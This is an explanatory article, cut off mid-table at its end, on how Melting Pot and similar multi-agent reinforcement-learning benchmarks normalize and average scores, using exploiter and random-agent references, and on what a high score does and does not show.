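# How Melting Pot and similar multi-agent benchmarks normalize and average scores, and what a high score means

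## What Melting Pot measures: agents under test among unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot is a suite of simulated multi-player games that tests how well agents cope with players they have never met. Researchers at DeepMind released it in 2021, mainly to compare algorithms for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each test measures the average reward of the agents under test, and a headline score combines the results of many tests. A high score might mean that the agents cooperate, that they exploit the other players, or only that they are good at the game. Which interpretation the score supports depends on what it includes.

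Agents that train together get used to one another, and habits that work well among familiar partners can fail when the partners change. Melting Pot is designed to test for this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a maker of self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a few among human drivers and rival makes or the majority on the road, and the mix may change from day to day. The cars have to drive well either way, and traffic has to keep moving even if every car on the road behaves as they do.

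### Substrates, bots and scenarios

A *substrate* is the physical part of a game, which includes the map, objects, rules and rewards but not the players. The example throughout is Clean Up, a substrate in which seven players move around a map with an orchard and a river. A player earns one point for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, past a certain level, stops it. Any player can clean the river, but only the stretch of water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to do so. Cleaning earns no points, so although everyone benefits from a clean river, each player does better if others clean it. Players also carry a beam that removes any player it hits from the game for 50 steps.

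No one tells the agents these rules. Each sees a small window of the map as raw pixels and has to work out the rest from its rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent's *return* is the total reward it collects over an episode, or one full play of the game. In Clean Up, that is the number of apples it collects. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden cleaning rules to Clean Up and tests language models on it, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol.

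The agents under test form the *focal population*. They may train on the substrate without limit and by any method. At test time they share the map with a *background population* of co-players, which Leibo and colleagues call *bots*. The designers built these bots beforehand and kept them out of training. Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a substrate, a particular background population, and a fixed number of places for each population. The focal agents do not learn during a scenario, so they must rely on what they learned among themselves in training.

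The bots are reinforcement learners too. A designer decides how a bot should behave and trains it with special rewards for the relevant events. Where no single reward produces the behaviour, the designer trains several simple behaviours and combines them with a short script of if-then rules. One such Clean Up bot cleans only while other players are cleaning. Candidate bots then play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the designers discard those that fail to behave as intended. This method gives the designers tight control over the social situation. It also means that each background population reflects a designer's idea of a society, whether of altruists, free riders or grudge-holders, and a score applies to that particular population.

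The raw results show how much an agent's score depends on its co-players. Leibo and colleagues trained agents on Clean Up with a standard algorithm, A3C, in which each agent pursued its own reward. When the trained agents played among themselves, they collected 0.0 apples each. With no further training, the same agents collected 91.5 each among bots that spend nearly all their time cleaning, and 0.0 among bots that never clean.

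### The focal per-capita return

The 91.5 in that example is a *focal per-capita return*, the main measure in every version of Melting Pot. Write m for the number of focal players in a scenario, and R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₘ for their expected returns. Then

R = (1/m) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ).

"Expected" here means averaged over everything random: how the episode unfolds, which bots appear, and which of the trained agents fill the focal places. Evaluators estimate R by playing a number of episodes and taking the mean.

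One Clean Up scenario puts two focal players among five bots. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first focal player averages 130 apples an episode and the second 70. Then m is 2, and R = (130 + 70)/2 = 100, because the average leaves out the bots. R is 100 whether the bots average 120 apples each, for a group total of 800, or 5 each, for a group total of 225. The second case could arise if the focal players took most of the apples while the bots cleaned the river.

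R doesn't depend on the bots' returns or on how the two focal players split the reward. It is the same whether each focal player collects 100 apples or one collects 200 while the other cleans the whole time and collects none.

Bots can still affect R indirectly, through their effect on the focal players' rewards. If the bots stop cleaning when others stop, a focal population that leaves all the work to them will soon run out of apples, and R will fall. If the bots clean regardless, the focal players can leave the work to them without this penalty. How much R reflects the focal players' treatment of others therefore depends on how the bots in a given scenario respond to it.

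In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) considered using the total return of all players instead, but decided against it because that total is always zero in a zero-sum game. They kept the bots' mean return, called the *background per-capita return*, as a secondary measure. In the invented example, it would be 120 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The choice matters because the score has since been presented as a measure of cooperative intelligence. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define this as an agent's ability to reach its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and many co-players, but they compute the average focal per-capita return. To connect the score to the definition, they restricted their contest to scenarios in which an agent can do well for itself while raising the group's welfare.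 This restriction does not rule out scenarios in which an agent can also do well without raising the group's welfare.

### Majority, minority and copies of oneself

A scenario in which focal players outnumber bots is in *resident mode*. It shows whether a way of life that the focal agents developed in training survives a few strangers. When bots outnumber focal players the scenario is in *visitor mode*, and the newcomers have to read the habits of the majority and fit in with them, or at least find a way to profit from them. Some scenarios in the 2021 suite are half and half. Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for Clean Up, of which these six give the range:

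| Focal players | Bots | What the bots do | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean most of the time, whatever the others do | Visitor |
| 4 | 3 | Collect apples and never clean | Resident |
| 3 | 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Visitor |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans while at least two others clean | Resident |
| 5 | 2 | Start cleaning only when at least three others clean | Resident |
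| 2 | 5 | Follow the same cautious rule | Visitor |

No fixed habit suits all six. When the co-players always clean, the focal players do best by eating, and the designers say that any who clean are wasting their time. When the co-players are free riders, the focal players must do all the cleaning, fast enough that some apples are left when they get back to the orchard. The researcher does not know in advance how many agents a scenario will use, so a population has to cope both as a small minority and as nearly the whole group.

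The 2021 suite also has a *universalization* mode, which uses no bots. The evaluator draws a single policy (the rule by which one trained agent picks its actions) from the focal population and gives a copy of it to every player. This tests what happens when everyone behaves the same way. In Clean Up, it exposes free riders, because nobody cleans when all seven players free ride, and also agents that clean so much that nobody eats.

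In the other modes, the evaluator fills each focal place with a separate random draw from the trained agents, so the same agent can appear twice in one episode and another not at all. Leibo and colleagues chose this to penalize populations that rely on a fixed division of labour. For example, seven trained agents, of which two always clean the river and five always eat, may do very well together. But when four random draws from this group play with three free riders, the chance that no cleaner is drawn and nobody cleans the river is (5/7)⁴, or about 26 percent.

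Something like this seems to have happened in the results. Leibo and colleagues trained a *prosocial variant* of each algorithm, in which every agent learns from the group's mean reward instead of its own. In Clean Up with its training partners, V-MPO's prosocial variant collected 188.6 apples per player, the best result of any algorithm, but it collected 13.5 in universalization mode. In a chemistry-themed substrate, the score of another algorithm, OPRE, fell from 237.9 to 1.5. The researchers attributed this drop to specialists that expected others to do their part.

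Melting Pot allows specialization, which is often a sensible way to organize a group, but the agents have to arrange it on the spot. A company fielding a real fleet could instead decide which machines do what. One entry to the 2023 contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe used hand-written rules to divide the work. At the start of Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall and lined up, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became the cleaners.

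### The results that later sections draw on

Most of the evidence about Melting Pot scores comes from three sets of results. The first is from the original 2021 suite, which has 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios for two to sixteen players. Its games include pure competition, pure common interest, and dilemmas such as Clean Up. The 2021 paper tested three learning algorithms, plus prosocial variants wherever the game was not zero-sum. The second is from Melting Pot 2.0, which expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities or tastes, and repeated each training run three times.

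The third set comes from a public contest in 2023, which drew over 600 participants and used four substrates. One was Clean Up, with seven players. In a prisoner's dilemma for eight, players gather tokens for "cooperate" or "defect" before they meet. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players do best if they all plant berries of one colour, but they disagree about which. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim resources and can break into each other's rooms. Teams could study 22 public scenarios while they built their agents. The organizers ranked the teams on 51 other scenarios, using 80 episodes per submission and counting each team's best result from up to three submissions.

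Twenty-three teams reached this final evaluation, and eight of them beat the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0. Some of the held-out scenarios were not entirely new to the teams. In a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 of the 51 and could adjust their agents in response, though they never saw the bots' code. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of 26 submissions, found no trend in scores from earlier to later episodes, so averaging over episodes at least does not hide a drift.

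Melting Pot's design has since been extended from pixel games to language-model agents. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest that applied the concepts of substrates, background populations, and resident and visitor modes to five text-based settings. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted entries.

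Evaluators start with the raw focal per-capita return in each scenario. These returns come on very different scales. In 2021, some Clean Up returns reached several hundred, while no agent in the two-player version of rock-paper-scissors reached 0.4, so a plain average would mostly reflect the games with the largest returns. Evaluators therefore rescale each raw return to a *normalized score*, where 0 is typically the return of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the return of an agent that trained on the test scenario itself. They then average the normalized scores over scenarios and substrates, and rank the algorithms or teams by that average.

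## From raw return to a score between 0 and 1

Evaluators rescale returns because the same number of points can be a good result in one game and a poor one in another. In the 2021 results of Leibo and colleagues, an A3C agent that joined eight aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms collected 27.3 points, while an agent that had practised with the same bots collected 273.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, an A3C agent that joined seven unforgiving bots collected 32.9 points, while an agent that had practised with those bots collected 36.8. A3C therefore did badly in Territory: Rooms and quite well in the prisoner's dilemma, even though its returns were similar.

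Games also differ in scale, as the returns in Clean Up and rock-paper-scissors showed, and a return of zero does not represent the same level of play in every game. A random agent had a return of 247.8 in one cooking scenario, presumably because its partners could cook without it, and −18.9 in one Allelopathic Harvest scenario.

### The formula

Melting Pot's designers deal with both differences by *min-max normalization*. Let R be the focal per-capita return in a scenario, and let L and U be a lower and an upper reference return for that same scenario. The normalized score is

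s = (R − L) / (U − L).

An agent scores 0 if its return equals L, 1 if it equals U, and 0.5 if it is halfway between them. Subtracting L sets the zero point at the lower reference. Dividing by U − L converts the game's own points into units of the distance between the two references.

In the Territory: Rooms scenario, the random agent collected 1.8, so A3C's score is (27.3 − 1.8) / (273.4 − 1.8), or 0.09. In the prisoner's dilemma scenario, the random agent collected 5.4, so A3C's score is (32.9 − 5.4) / (36.8 − 5.4), or 0.88. A3C's scores in the two scenarios are far apart even though its raw returns, 27.3 and 32.9, were similar.

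Because the formula is linear, it preserves the order of the agents within a scenario and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. But the effect of one extra point of raw return differs between scenarios. It adds 0.004 to the score in this Territory: Rooms scenario and 0.03 in the prisoner's dilemma scenario. The size of this effect depends entirely on L and U, and therefore on which agents supply them.

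### Random agents and exploiters

Two agents are meant to supply the references. The *random agent* ignores what it sees and picks each action with equal probability. It needs no training, and its return shows what a player with no skill gets in a scenario.

The *exploiter* trains directly on a test scenario, which the agents under test may not do. For the 2021 suite, Leibo and colleagues trained their A3C algorithm on a single scenario for up to a billion steps, with that scenario's bots as its co-players and its own return as its only reward. The agents under test also trained for a billion steps, but only with one another. The exploiter's return therefore estimates what a similar learner could get if it already knew the bots, and the gap between that return and a tested agent's roughly measures how much return the agent loses because the bots are unfamiliar.

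For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues kept the method with small changes. They trained exploiters with either ACB (the 2021 suite's A3C, renamed and with some additions) or OPRE, for the same billion steps as the agents under test. They chose the algorithms' settings partly by how well the algorithms performed as exploiters on a limited set of substrates. They did not tune the settings on the ordinary agents' test scores, which would have let information about the tests leak into training.

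An exploiter is a learning agent, so its return only estimates the maximum possible return. A better algorithm or more training might find a better way to play. In scenarios with several focal players, the upper reference is also an average over exploiters that each pursue their own reward, which can be lower than what the same group could average by working together. Agapiou and colleagues call the two references "rough" bounds, and in some scenarios one or both are inaccurate.

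Every new scenario needs a new exploiter, because an exploiter trains on the specific scenario being tested. The universalization tests in the 2021 suite have no exploiter because they have no bots to train against.

### Three rules for choosing the references

Under the rule stated in both Melting Pot papers, the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. These need not be the random agent and the exploiter, although the papers introduce those two as lower and upper bounds. The 2023 contest instead took its reference scores from already published results.

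| Rule | Sets 0 | Sets 1 | Can a score leave the 0 to 1 range? | Can a new agent change the others' scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random–exploiter rule | The random agent | The exploiter | Yes | No |
| Comparison rule | The worst of all agents compared | The best of all agents compared | No | Yes |
| Published-baseline rule | The worst published baseline | The best published baseline | Yes | No |

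Leibo et al. and Agapiou et al. both used the comparison rule. The agents compared include the random agent and the exploiter, which Leibo et al. note are often the worst and the best. When they are, the comparison rule gives the same scores as the random–exploiter rule. The scores differ when a tested agent does worse than the random agent or better than the exploiter. In the universalization tests, which have no exploiter, the comparison rule gives a score of 1 to whichever tested algorithm did best, even if it played poorly.

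The comparison rule would have been impractical for the contest, because each new entry could have changed the scores of all the earlier ones. AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, announced that the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline in each scenario would count as 0 and the best as 1. This published-baseline rule fixes the range that the comparison rule produced in 2022, so later entries are scored against that range without changing it. The leaderboard used the random–exploiter rule for a time before the organizers corrected it.

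### One scenario worked through

Allelopathic Harvest illustrates how the choice of rule affects a score. A player gets two points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and one point for any other. Players can also hit each other with a beam. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, a player hit twice within 50 steps loses ten points. Such penalties would explain how an agent can finish below zero.

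In scenario 0 of the 2021 suite, the random agent collected −18.9 and the exploiter 66.8. These are also the lowest and highest returns of any agent compared, so the random–exploiter rule and the comparison rule give the same scores. The two returns are 85.7 points apart. V-MPO collected 60.7, so its score is (60.7 + 18.9) / 85.7, or 0.93. A3C collected 42.6, so its score is 0.72.

Suppose a new agent collects 75. If the references stay fixed, it scores 1.10 and no other score changes. If the best agent's return defines 1, the new agent scores 1, the distance between the references grows to 93.9 points, and every other score above 0 falls.

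| Agent | Raw return | Score with fixed references | Score if the best agent defines 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined newcomer | 75.0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Exploiter | 66.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| V-MPO | 60.7 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OPRE, prosocial variant | 50.6 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| A3C | 42.6 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| OPRE | 36.4 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Random agent | −18.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

V-MPO drops from 0.93 to 0.85 although it played as before. A very bad newcomer would instead raise the other agents' scores and bring them closer together. Suppose an agent had collected −40, perhaps by provoking the other players into hitting it repeatedly. With fixed references it would score −0.25. Under the comparison rule its return would set the new 0, V-MPO would rise to 0.94 and A3C to 0.77, and the gap between them would narrow from 0.21 to 0.17.

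Scores from two papers that use the comparison rule therefore can't be compared directly, even when both papers tested the same scenario. Comparing them requires the raw returns. Leibo and colleagues reported these for every agent and scenario, so anyone can recompute the 2021 scores under a different rule.

### What scores above 1 and below 0 mean

The imagined newcomer's score of 1.10 means that it beat the exploiter by a tenth of the gap between the random agent's return and the exploiter's. It collected 12 percent more points than the exploiter, not 10 percent more. Similarly, V-MPO scored 0.93 but collected 91 percent of the exploiter's points, and its score doesn't mean that its play was 93 percent perfect. The difference between an agent's score and its share of the exploiter's points can be very large in games where the random agent does well.

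Under the published-baseline rule, a score above 1 in a scenario means the focal players' average return was higher than the best baseline's, and a score below 0 means it was lower than the worst baseline's. R, L and U are all focal returns, so the score doesn't measure the bots' returns.

Scores above 1 were common among the contest's stronger entries. In *Beyond the high score*, the reanalysis of 26 contest submissions, the mean normalized score is about 1.2. The mean can be this high even though only eight of the 23 teams passed 1.0, because it is taken over submissions and a team could have up to three in the final evaluation. A few very high scores can also raise the mean, since the published-baseline rule has no ceiling.

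Some published scores from the contest have been normalized twice. *Beyond the high score* applies min-max normalization again, this time to the contest scores, because its statistical model requires values between 0 and 1. Trivedi and colleagues did the same for their analysis of what each entry was good at. After this second step, 1 represents the highest score in the data rather than the best baseline. For example, if the contest scores ran from −0.5 to 3, an entry that matched the best baseline would appear at 0.43, which would look like a poor result to a reader who took it for a leaderboard score.

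### An average of 1 is a composite

Under the comparison rule and the published-baseline rule, the agent that defines a score of 1 can change from scenario to scenario, because the best baseline in one may not be the best in another. An average score of 1 then represents a hypothetical agent that matches the best performer in each scenario.

The 2021 suite has two scenarios with bots for Territory: Open, a game in which players claim land by colouring it. A3C did best in scenario 0 and V-MPO in scenario 1. The scores under the comparison rule are as follows.

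| Agent | Return in scenario 0 | Score | Return in scenario 1 | Score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | 40.5 | 0.74 | 94.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| A3C | 53.1 | 1.00 | 60.4 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Exploiter | 45.1 | 0.83 | 60.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The best agent averages 0.87. A later entry that averaged 0.90 against the same fixed references would beat every existing agent's average, yet still score below 1, the mark that supposedly represents the best of them.

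Trivedi and colleagues describe a contest score above 1.0 as outperforming the best baseline, which is accurate for a single scenario but understates what the eight successful teams did over 51 scenarios. Unless one baseline came first in all 51, no single baseline averaged as high as 1.0. The description may also be unfair to some of the other fifteen teams, because a team at 0.95 could have had a higher average than any individual baseline and still have counted as failing to beat "the best baseline".

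### Which baselines the contest used

The height of that mark depends on whether the exploiters counted as baselines. If they did, entries had to compete with agents that had trained on the test scenarios. Otherwise, entries only had to beat ordinary agents such as ACB, V-MPO and OPRE, which, like the contestants' agents, first encountered the bots in the test.

The evidence suggests that the baselines include the exploiter and the random policy. Trivedi and colleagues write that they used both in finding the best and worst methods for normalization. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the organizers' notice about the leaderboard, supports this. It says that the organizers are replacing the exploiter and random returns with the highest and lowest Melting Pot 2.0 baselines, and that for most scenarios "these are the same". The highest baseline can only be the same as the exploiter in most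 scenarios if the exploiter is one of the baselines.

It is unclear where the reference returns for the final ranking came from. The 22 public scenarios of the development phase were from Melting Pot 2.0, so they already had baseline results, but the 51 scenarios of the final evaluation were new. Trivedi and colleagues state that they normalized scores by the best and worst baselines reported for Melting Pot 2.0. They do not explain how a 2022 report could include returns for scenarios that the organizers made for a 2023 contest.

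The organizers may have run the old baseline agents on the new scenarios and trained a new exploiter for each one. Several of them had built Melting Pot, so they were well placed to do this, and only this procedure gives a score of 1 its stated meaning. Or they may have reused each range from a similar public scenario. That would be much less reliable, because the new scenarios had different numbers of focal players and different bot behavior, and such differences can change returns a lot, as they did for A3C in Clean Up. A score above 1 might then show only that the new bots were more generous than the old ones.

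The uncertainty affects the claim that eight teams beat the best baseline, which depends on the value of U, but not the order of the teams within any one scenario, since every team's score there was calculated with the same L and U.

### A results table from 2026

Some later papers report normalized Melting Pot results without stating the rule they used, so the reader has to infer it from the numbers. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method meant to stop agents from cycling as they adapt to one another. It compares two versions of the method with five existing algorithms on ten Melting Pot games and gives the results as percentages. In every game, at least one method scores 100.0, and an older algorithm called COMA scores 0.0.

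The comparison rule produces this pattern when the seven methods are the only agents compared. A fixed range from Melting Pot 2.0 would be unlikely to place the best and worst methods at exactly 100 and 0 in all ten games. The rule fits two of the games less well, because two methods share the top score of 100.0 in each, which requires their returns to be almost identical. They may have tied, or the researchers may have used an additional step, such as a cap.

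The tests also seem to differ from Melting Pot's own. Zhang and colleagues call the ten games scenarios, but the names are those of substrates, and the agents trained directly on them for 10 million steps each. The percentages therefore appear to measure how well agents do with their training partners rather than with unfamiliar bots.

If the table does use the comparison rule, its percentages depend heavily on which methods the researchers chose to include. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, scores 86.2 percent in Clean Up. Without the two versions of the new method, MAPPO would be the best remaining method and would score 100. If the researchers had left out only COMA, the next-worst algorithm would have dropped from 70.6 to 0, and MAPPO would have scored 53.

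## When the reference agents fail

A normalized score is easy to interpret if random play is about the worst an agent can do in a scenario and the exploiter's play is close to the best, but neither is always true. In one of the Territory: Open scenarios, V-MPO easily beat the exploiter, although only the exploiter had trained with the bots. In more extreme cases in Melting Pot 2.0, an exploiter did no better than the random agent.

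### Exploiters that did no better than random

Agapiou and colleagues list sixteen such scenarios, out of more than 250.

| Game | Scenarios | What the game or test involves |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 | Four focal players share the map with three bots that never clean |
| Collaborative Cooking (Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight maps) | 2 on each map | One bot never moves or helps |
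| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 | Bots attack other players and try to hold the rooms where apples grow |
| Paintball: King of the Hill | 0, 1 and 3 | Two teams fight to keep a central area painted in their own colour |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 | Predators hunt prey, which gather apples and acorns |
| Running with Scissors: Repeated | 0 to 4 | Two players gather items and then play rock-paper-scissors with them |
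| Territory: Inside Out | 1 | Players claim land by colouring it |

The failed exploiters in Running with Scissors used the ACB algorithm. The researchers trained replacements with OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several learners, and these did well. This showed that an agent could learn to beat the bots, and that the ceiling had been low only because ACB had not learned to do so. Agapiou and colleagues report no replacements for the other eleven scenarios, so it is unclear how many of those a different algorithm could have learned.

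The list covers only complete failures. An exploiter that beat the random agent by a small margin is not on it, even if a better learner could have collected ten times as much reward. So more than sixteen scenarios probably have a ceiling that is too low.

### Why the exploiters failed

Leibo and colleagues, who saw the same problem in the 2021 suite, give two explanations. One is that some bots are too strong for a beginner to learn against. In scenarios 1 and 3 of King of the Hill, the designers used a special training reward to teach the bots to enter the other team's base and zap players as soon as they appear. An exploiter starts out knowing nothing and meets these bots from its first episode, so it has few chances to discover anything that works. The agents under test practise with one another, so their opponents start out equally unskilled and improve at about the same rate. This can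 make them better players than the exploiter, even against bots they have never met.

The other explanation is that each exploiter learns selfishly, from its own return alone, which is a handicap in games where the focal players have to cooperate. In scenario 1 of Clean Up, the four focal players have to do all the cleaning, but each exploiter does better by staying in the orchard while the others clean. If all four learn to stay, nobody eats. Practice with the bots does not remove this incentive. Among the ordinary agents of 2022, only the prosocial variants learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up.

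Both explanations may apply to scenario 3 of Commons Harvest: Closed. The bots there attack other players, and three of the five focal players start outside the rooms where the apples grow. Players also need to harvest with restraint, because an apple is most likely to grow back when at least three others remain nearby and cannot grow back when none do. But a selfish player has a reason to take the last apple in a patch before someone else does, which destroys the patch permanently.

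In the four cooking scenarios, the more likely cause is a lack of feedback. Neither earlier explanation fits, because a bot that stands still is not a strong opponent and the players in a kitchen share a goal. The focal players have to carry out a whole recipe without the bot's help, and an untrained agent would have to complete the sequence by chance before it learned that doing so earns a reward. Most earlier research on this type of game added extra rewards during training to guide the agents. Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all games alike, and they describe exploration without them as very hard.

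### What a low ceiling does to the other scores

Suppose the random agent averages 1 apple in scenario 1 of Clean Up and the exploiter averages 1.2. The two best agents tested average 8 and 4, while a well-organized group could average 100. (These figures are invented.) Under the random–exploiter rule, the best agent scores (8 − 1) / (1.2 − 1), or 35. The score is this high because the two references are almost equal.

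The comparison rule, which Agapiou and colleagues used, prevents such extreme scores by giving the best agent a score of 1. The agent with 8 apples then scores 1.00 and the agent with 4 scores 0.43. If the well-organized group's result were set to 1 instead, the two agents would score 0.07 and 0.03. A reader who sees only the normalized scores would conclude that one agent had mastered the scenario, when it had collected 8 percent of the apples a well-organized group could collect. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores in these scenarios appear "artificially high".

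Under the 2023 contest's published-baseline rule, a low ceiling would inflate the scores of later entries instead. If the best baseline had collected 8 apples and a contest entry collected 50, the entry would score 7. One score that large can outweigh many ordinary ones in an average.

### When random play is not the floor

The lower reference, the random agent, can fail as well. In scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking, where the focal players join bots that cook competently, the random agent did better than every other agent, including the exploiter. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

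Under the comparison rule, the random agent then defines 1, so a perfect score represents a player that contributes nothing and does no harm. The random–exploiter rule reverses the ranking and rewards obstruction, because the random agent's return, which serves as the floor, is higher than the exploiter's, which serves as the ceiling. Suppose the random agent's return is 250 and the exploiter's is 200. An agent that hardly disturbs the bots and gets 240 scores (240 − 250) / (200 − 250), or 0.2. An agent that constantly gets in their way and gets 150 scores 2.0.

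In scenario 3 of Territory: Rooms and scenario 5 of Territory: Inside Out, the random agent beat some but not most of the trained agents, so it is a trained agent's score that is set to 0 on the normalized scale.

Coins has the opposite problem, because its random agent scores far too low. Two players each have a colour, and coins of both colours appear around a room. A player earns one point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour and defect by collecting everything. When both defect, whoever takes a coin earns one point and the other player loses two points half the time, so the pair's total averages zero.

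In scenario 2, the bot cooperates until the focal player takes a coin of the wrong colour, then defects for the next 100 steps. Suppose 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour.

- An agent that always cooperates collects its own 50 coins and loses nothing, so its return is 50.
- An agent that always defects keeps provoking the bot. Each of them takes 50 coins, half of them the wrong colour, so the agent's return is 50 − (2 × 25), or 0.
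- The random agent stumbles on 10 coins, five of each colour. It also provokes the bot, which takes the other 90, including 45 of the random agent's colour. Its return is 10 − (2 × 45), or −80.

If the exploiter learned to cooperate, the references are −80 and 50, and the defecting agent scores 80/130, or 0.62. That looks like the score of a fairly cooperative agent, although the agent never cooperated. If the exploiter also learned only to defect, the references are −80 and 0, and the defecting agent scores 1.00.

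Something similar happened in Melting Pot 2.0. The trained agents had high normalized scores in Coins, but the researchers watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate. These scores are most misleading in scenarios 1 to 4, where the bots punish defection and cooperating is the best strategy. In the other three, defecting maximizes an agent's own return, so a high-scoring defector has at least played the scenario correctly.

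Agapiou and colleagues report a very low random return for all seven Coins scenarios. This is odd for scenario 5, because a bot that collects only its own colour can't make the other player lose points. Perhaps that bot makes mistakes.

### Exploiters that share their reward

Leibo and colleagues suggested that exploiters might set a better ceiling in games like Clean Up if each learned from the focal group's mean reward. They would then be trained on the same quantity the benchmark measures, the focal per-capita return. A score of 1 would mean that the focal group did as well, on average, as a group trained together on the scenario with a common goal. Training would take as many steps as it does now, up to a billion for each scenario, or twice that if evaluators also trained the selfish exploiter and used whichever did better.

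Keeping both kinds of exploiter, those trained on individual returns and those trained on shared rewards, would be sensible, because shared rewards make learning harder in some ways. An agent that receives the group's mean reward can't easily tell which of its actions helped, and it may learn to do nothing while others earn the reward. In the 2022 results, prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones. Agapiou and colleagues did not adopt the suggestion and trained all their exploiters on individual returns.

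Sharing rewards also can't help where the exploiter failed for another reason. It changes nothing in King of the Hill, where teammates already receive the same reward, or in scenarios with a single focal player, such as those in Coins, where the group's mean return is that player's own return.

### Theoretical minimums and maximums

Evaluators can avoid reference agents by working out the lowest and highest scores a scenario allows. Smith and colleagues did this for the 2024 Concordia contest, in which language-model agents haggled, formed alliances and organized strikes. They replaced any score of minus infinity with the scenario's minimum, since one such score would make an average meaningless. The mean normalized score was 0.426. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in the easiest one agents averaged nearly 90 percent of the maximum.

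This method needs no training, and a new agent can never change the scale, but the bounds can be hard to find. In Coins, finding them takes a line of arithmetic, but in Clean Up the most apples that players could collect depends on the pollution, the random growth of apples and the time it takes to walk between the river and the orchard. A designer could choose a maximum that is certainly high enough, but if it is much too high, every score will be close to 0.

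A score of 1 means the best outcome that the scenario's bounds allow, but an agent may be unable to reach it with the co-players it meets. For example, a merchant can't get the best possible price from a partner who refuses to offer it. A score of 0 is also hard to interpret, because an agent might have to play badly on purpose to get it. Smith and colleagues conclude from the mean of 0.426 that agents have considerable room to improve. But the amount of room depends on how close to the maximum any agent could get with those co-players, and the average doesn't measure that.

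The difference can be large. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, scored the same agents both against the range of the game and against the best return possible with each partner. In their simplest game, two players choose one of eight actions in each of twenty rounds and do well when they match. In one version, each action pays a different amount, and some test partners always choose the same action, however little it pays. With these partners, agents trained by an established method called Fictitious Co-Play reached 37 percent of the game's range but 95 percent of the best possible return. The agents had adapted almost perfectly, and the first figure was low because many of their partners always chose actions that paid badly.

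### The best return possible with a given partner

Sriraman and colleagues call the second measure *coordination efficiency*. It is the agent's return with a partner divided by the highest return any agent could get with that partner, so a score of 1 means the agent did as well as possible.

The measure also gives more weight to mistakes made with partners that offer little reward. Agents trained with ConventionPlay, the researchers' own method, first test whether a partner will switch to a higher-reward action, which wastes a few rounds if the partner never switches. On the game's range the loss looks trivial, with ConventionPlay at 36.6 percent and Fictitious Co-Play at 37.4. In coordination efficiency the gap is wider, 86 percent against 95, because the reward lost in those few rounds is a large share of what is available with such a partner.

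The highest possible return is rarely known exactly, so Sriraman and colleagues approximated it. For a partner with one fixed habit, they used the return it gets when it plays with a copy of itself. For an adaptable partner, they used the best return it gets with any policy that follows a habit it can adopt. Both methods need extra episodes but no extra training. They work because the games are purely cooperative and the researchers built the partners themselves. Pairing a partner with its copy would fail as a method in Clean Up, because a group of identical free riders collects nothing, while a visitor willing to clean could do better with them.

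*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar ratio, *best-response proximity*, but for the denominator it trains an approximate *best response* to each test partner, an agent that specializes in playing with that partner. It divides the tested agent's return by the specialist's and averages the middle half of the results. A score of 1 means the agent did as well with an unfamiliar partner as the specialist did. In a football game, the best method scored 0.81, while agents trained only with copies of themselves scored 0.20.

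The ratio also showed that the tested agents fell further short of the specialists with expert partners than with mediocre ones. Raw returns can hide this weakness because a team with an expert may earn more points even if the other player adapts to the expert badly.

The amount of training rises quickly in games with more than two players, because Wang and colleagues also train a specialist for every combination of partners. Ten partners in groups of one, two or three make 175 combinations, even if no partner appears twice in a group. Melting Pot would need little extra training, since each scenario already has an exploiter that is an approximate best response to the scenario's bots.

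For the same reason, best-response proximity shares the exploiter's main weakness, which is that other agents look good by comparison if the specialist learns badly. Two features of ZSC-Eval reduce this risk. All players on a team share the game's reward, so the specialist has no reason to be selfish. Each partner also learns alongside its specialist from the beginning, so the specialist doesn't have to start with a partner that is already fully trained. Specialists for combinations of partners don't have this second advantage because they train after the partners are finished.

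### The Coins example under each scale

With the invented returns from Coins, the score depends heavily on the choice of scale. The theoretical minimum return is −100, when the bot takes every coin, and the maximum is 100, when the focal player does.

| Scale | Return that counts as 1 | Agent that cooperates (50) | Agent that defects (0) | Random agent (−80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
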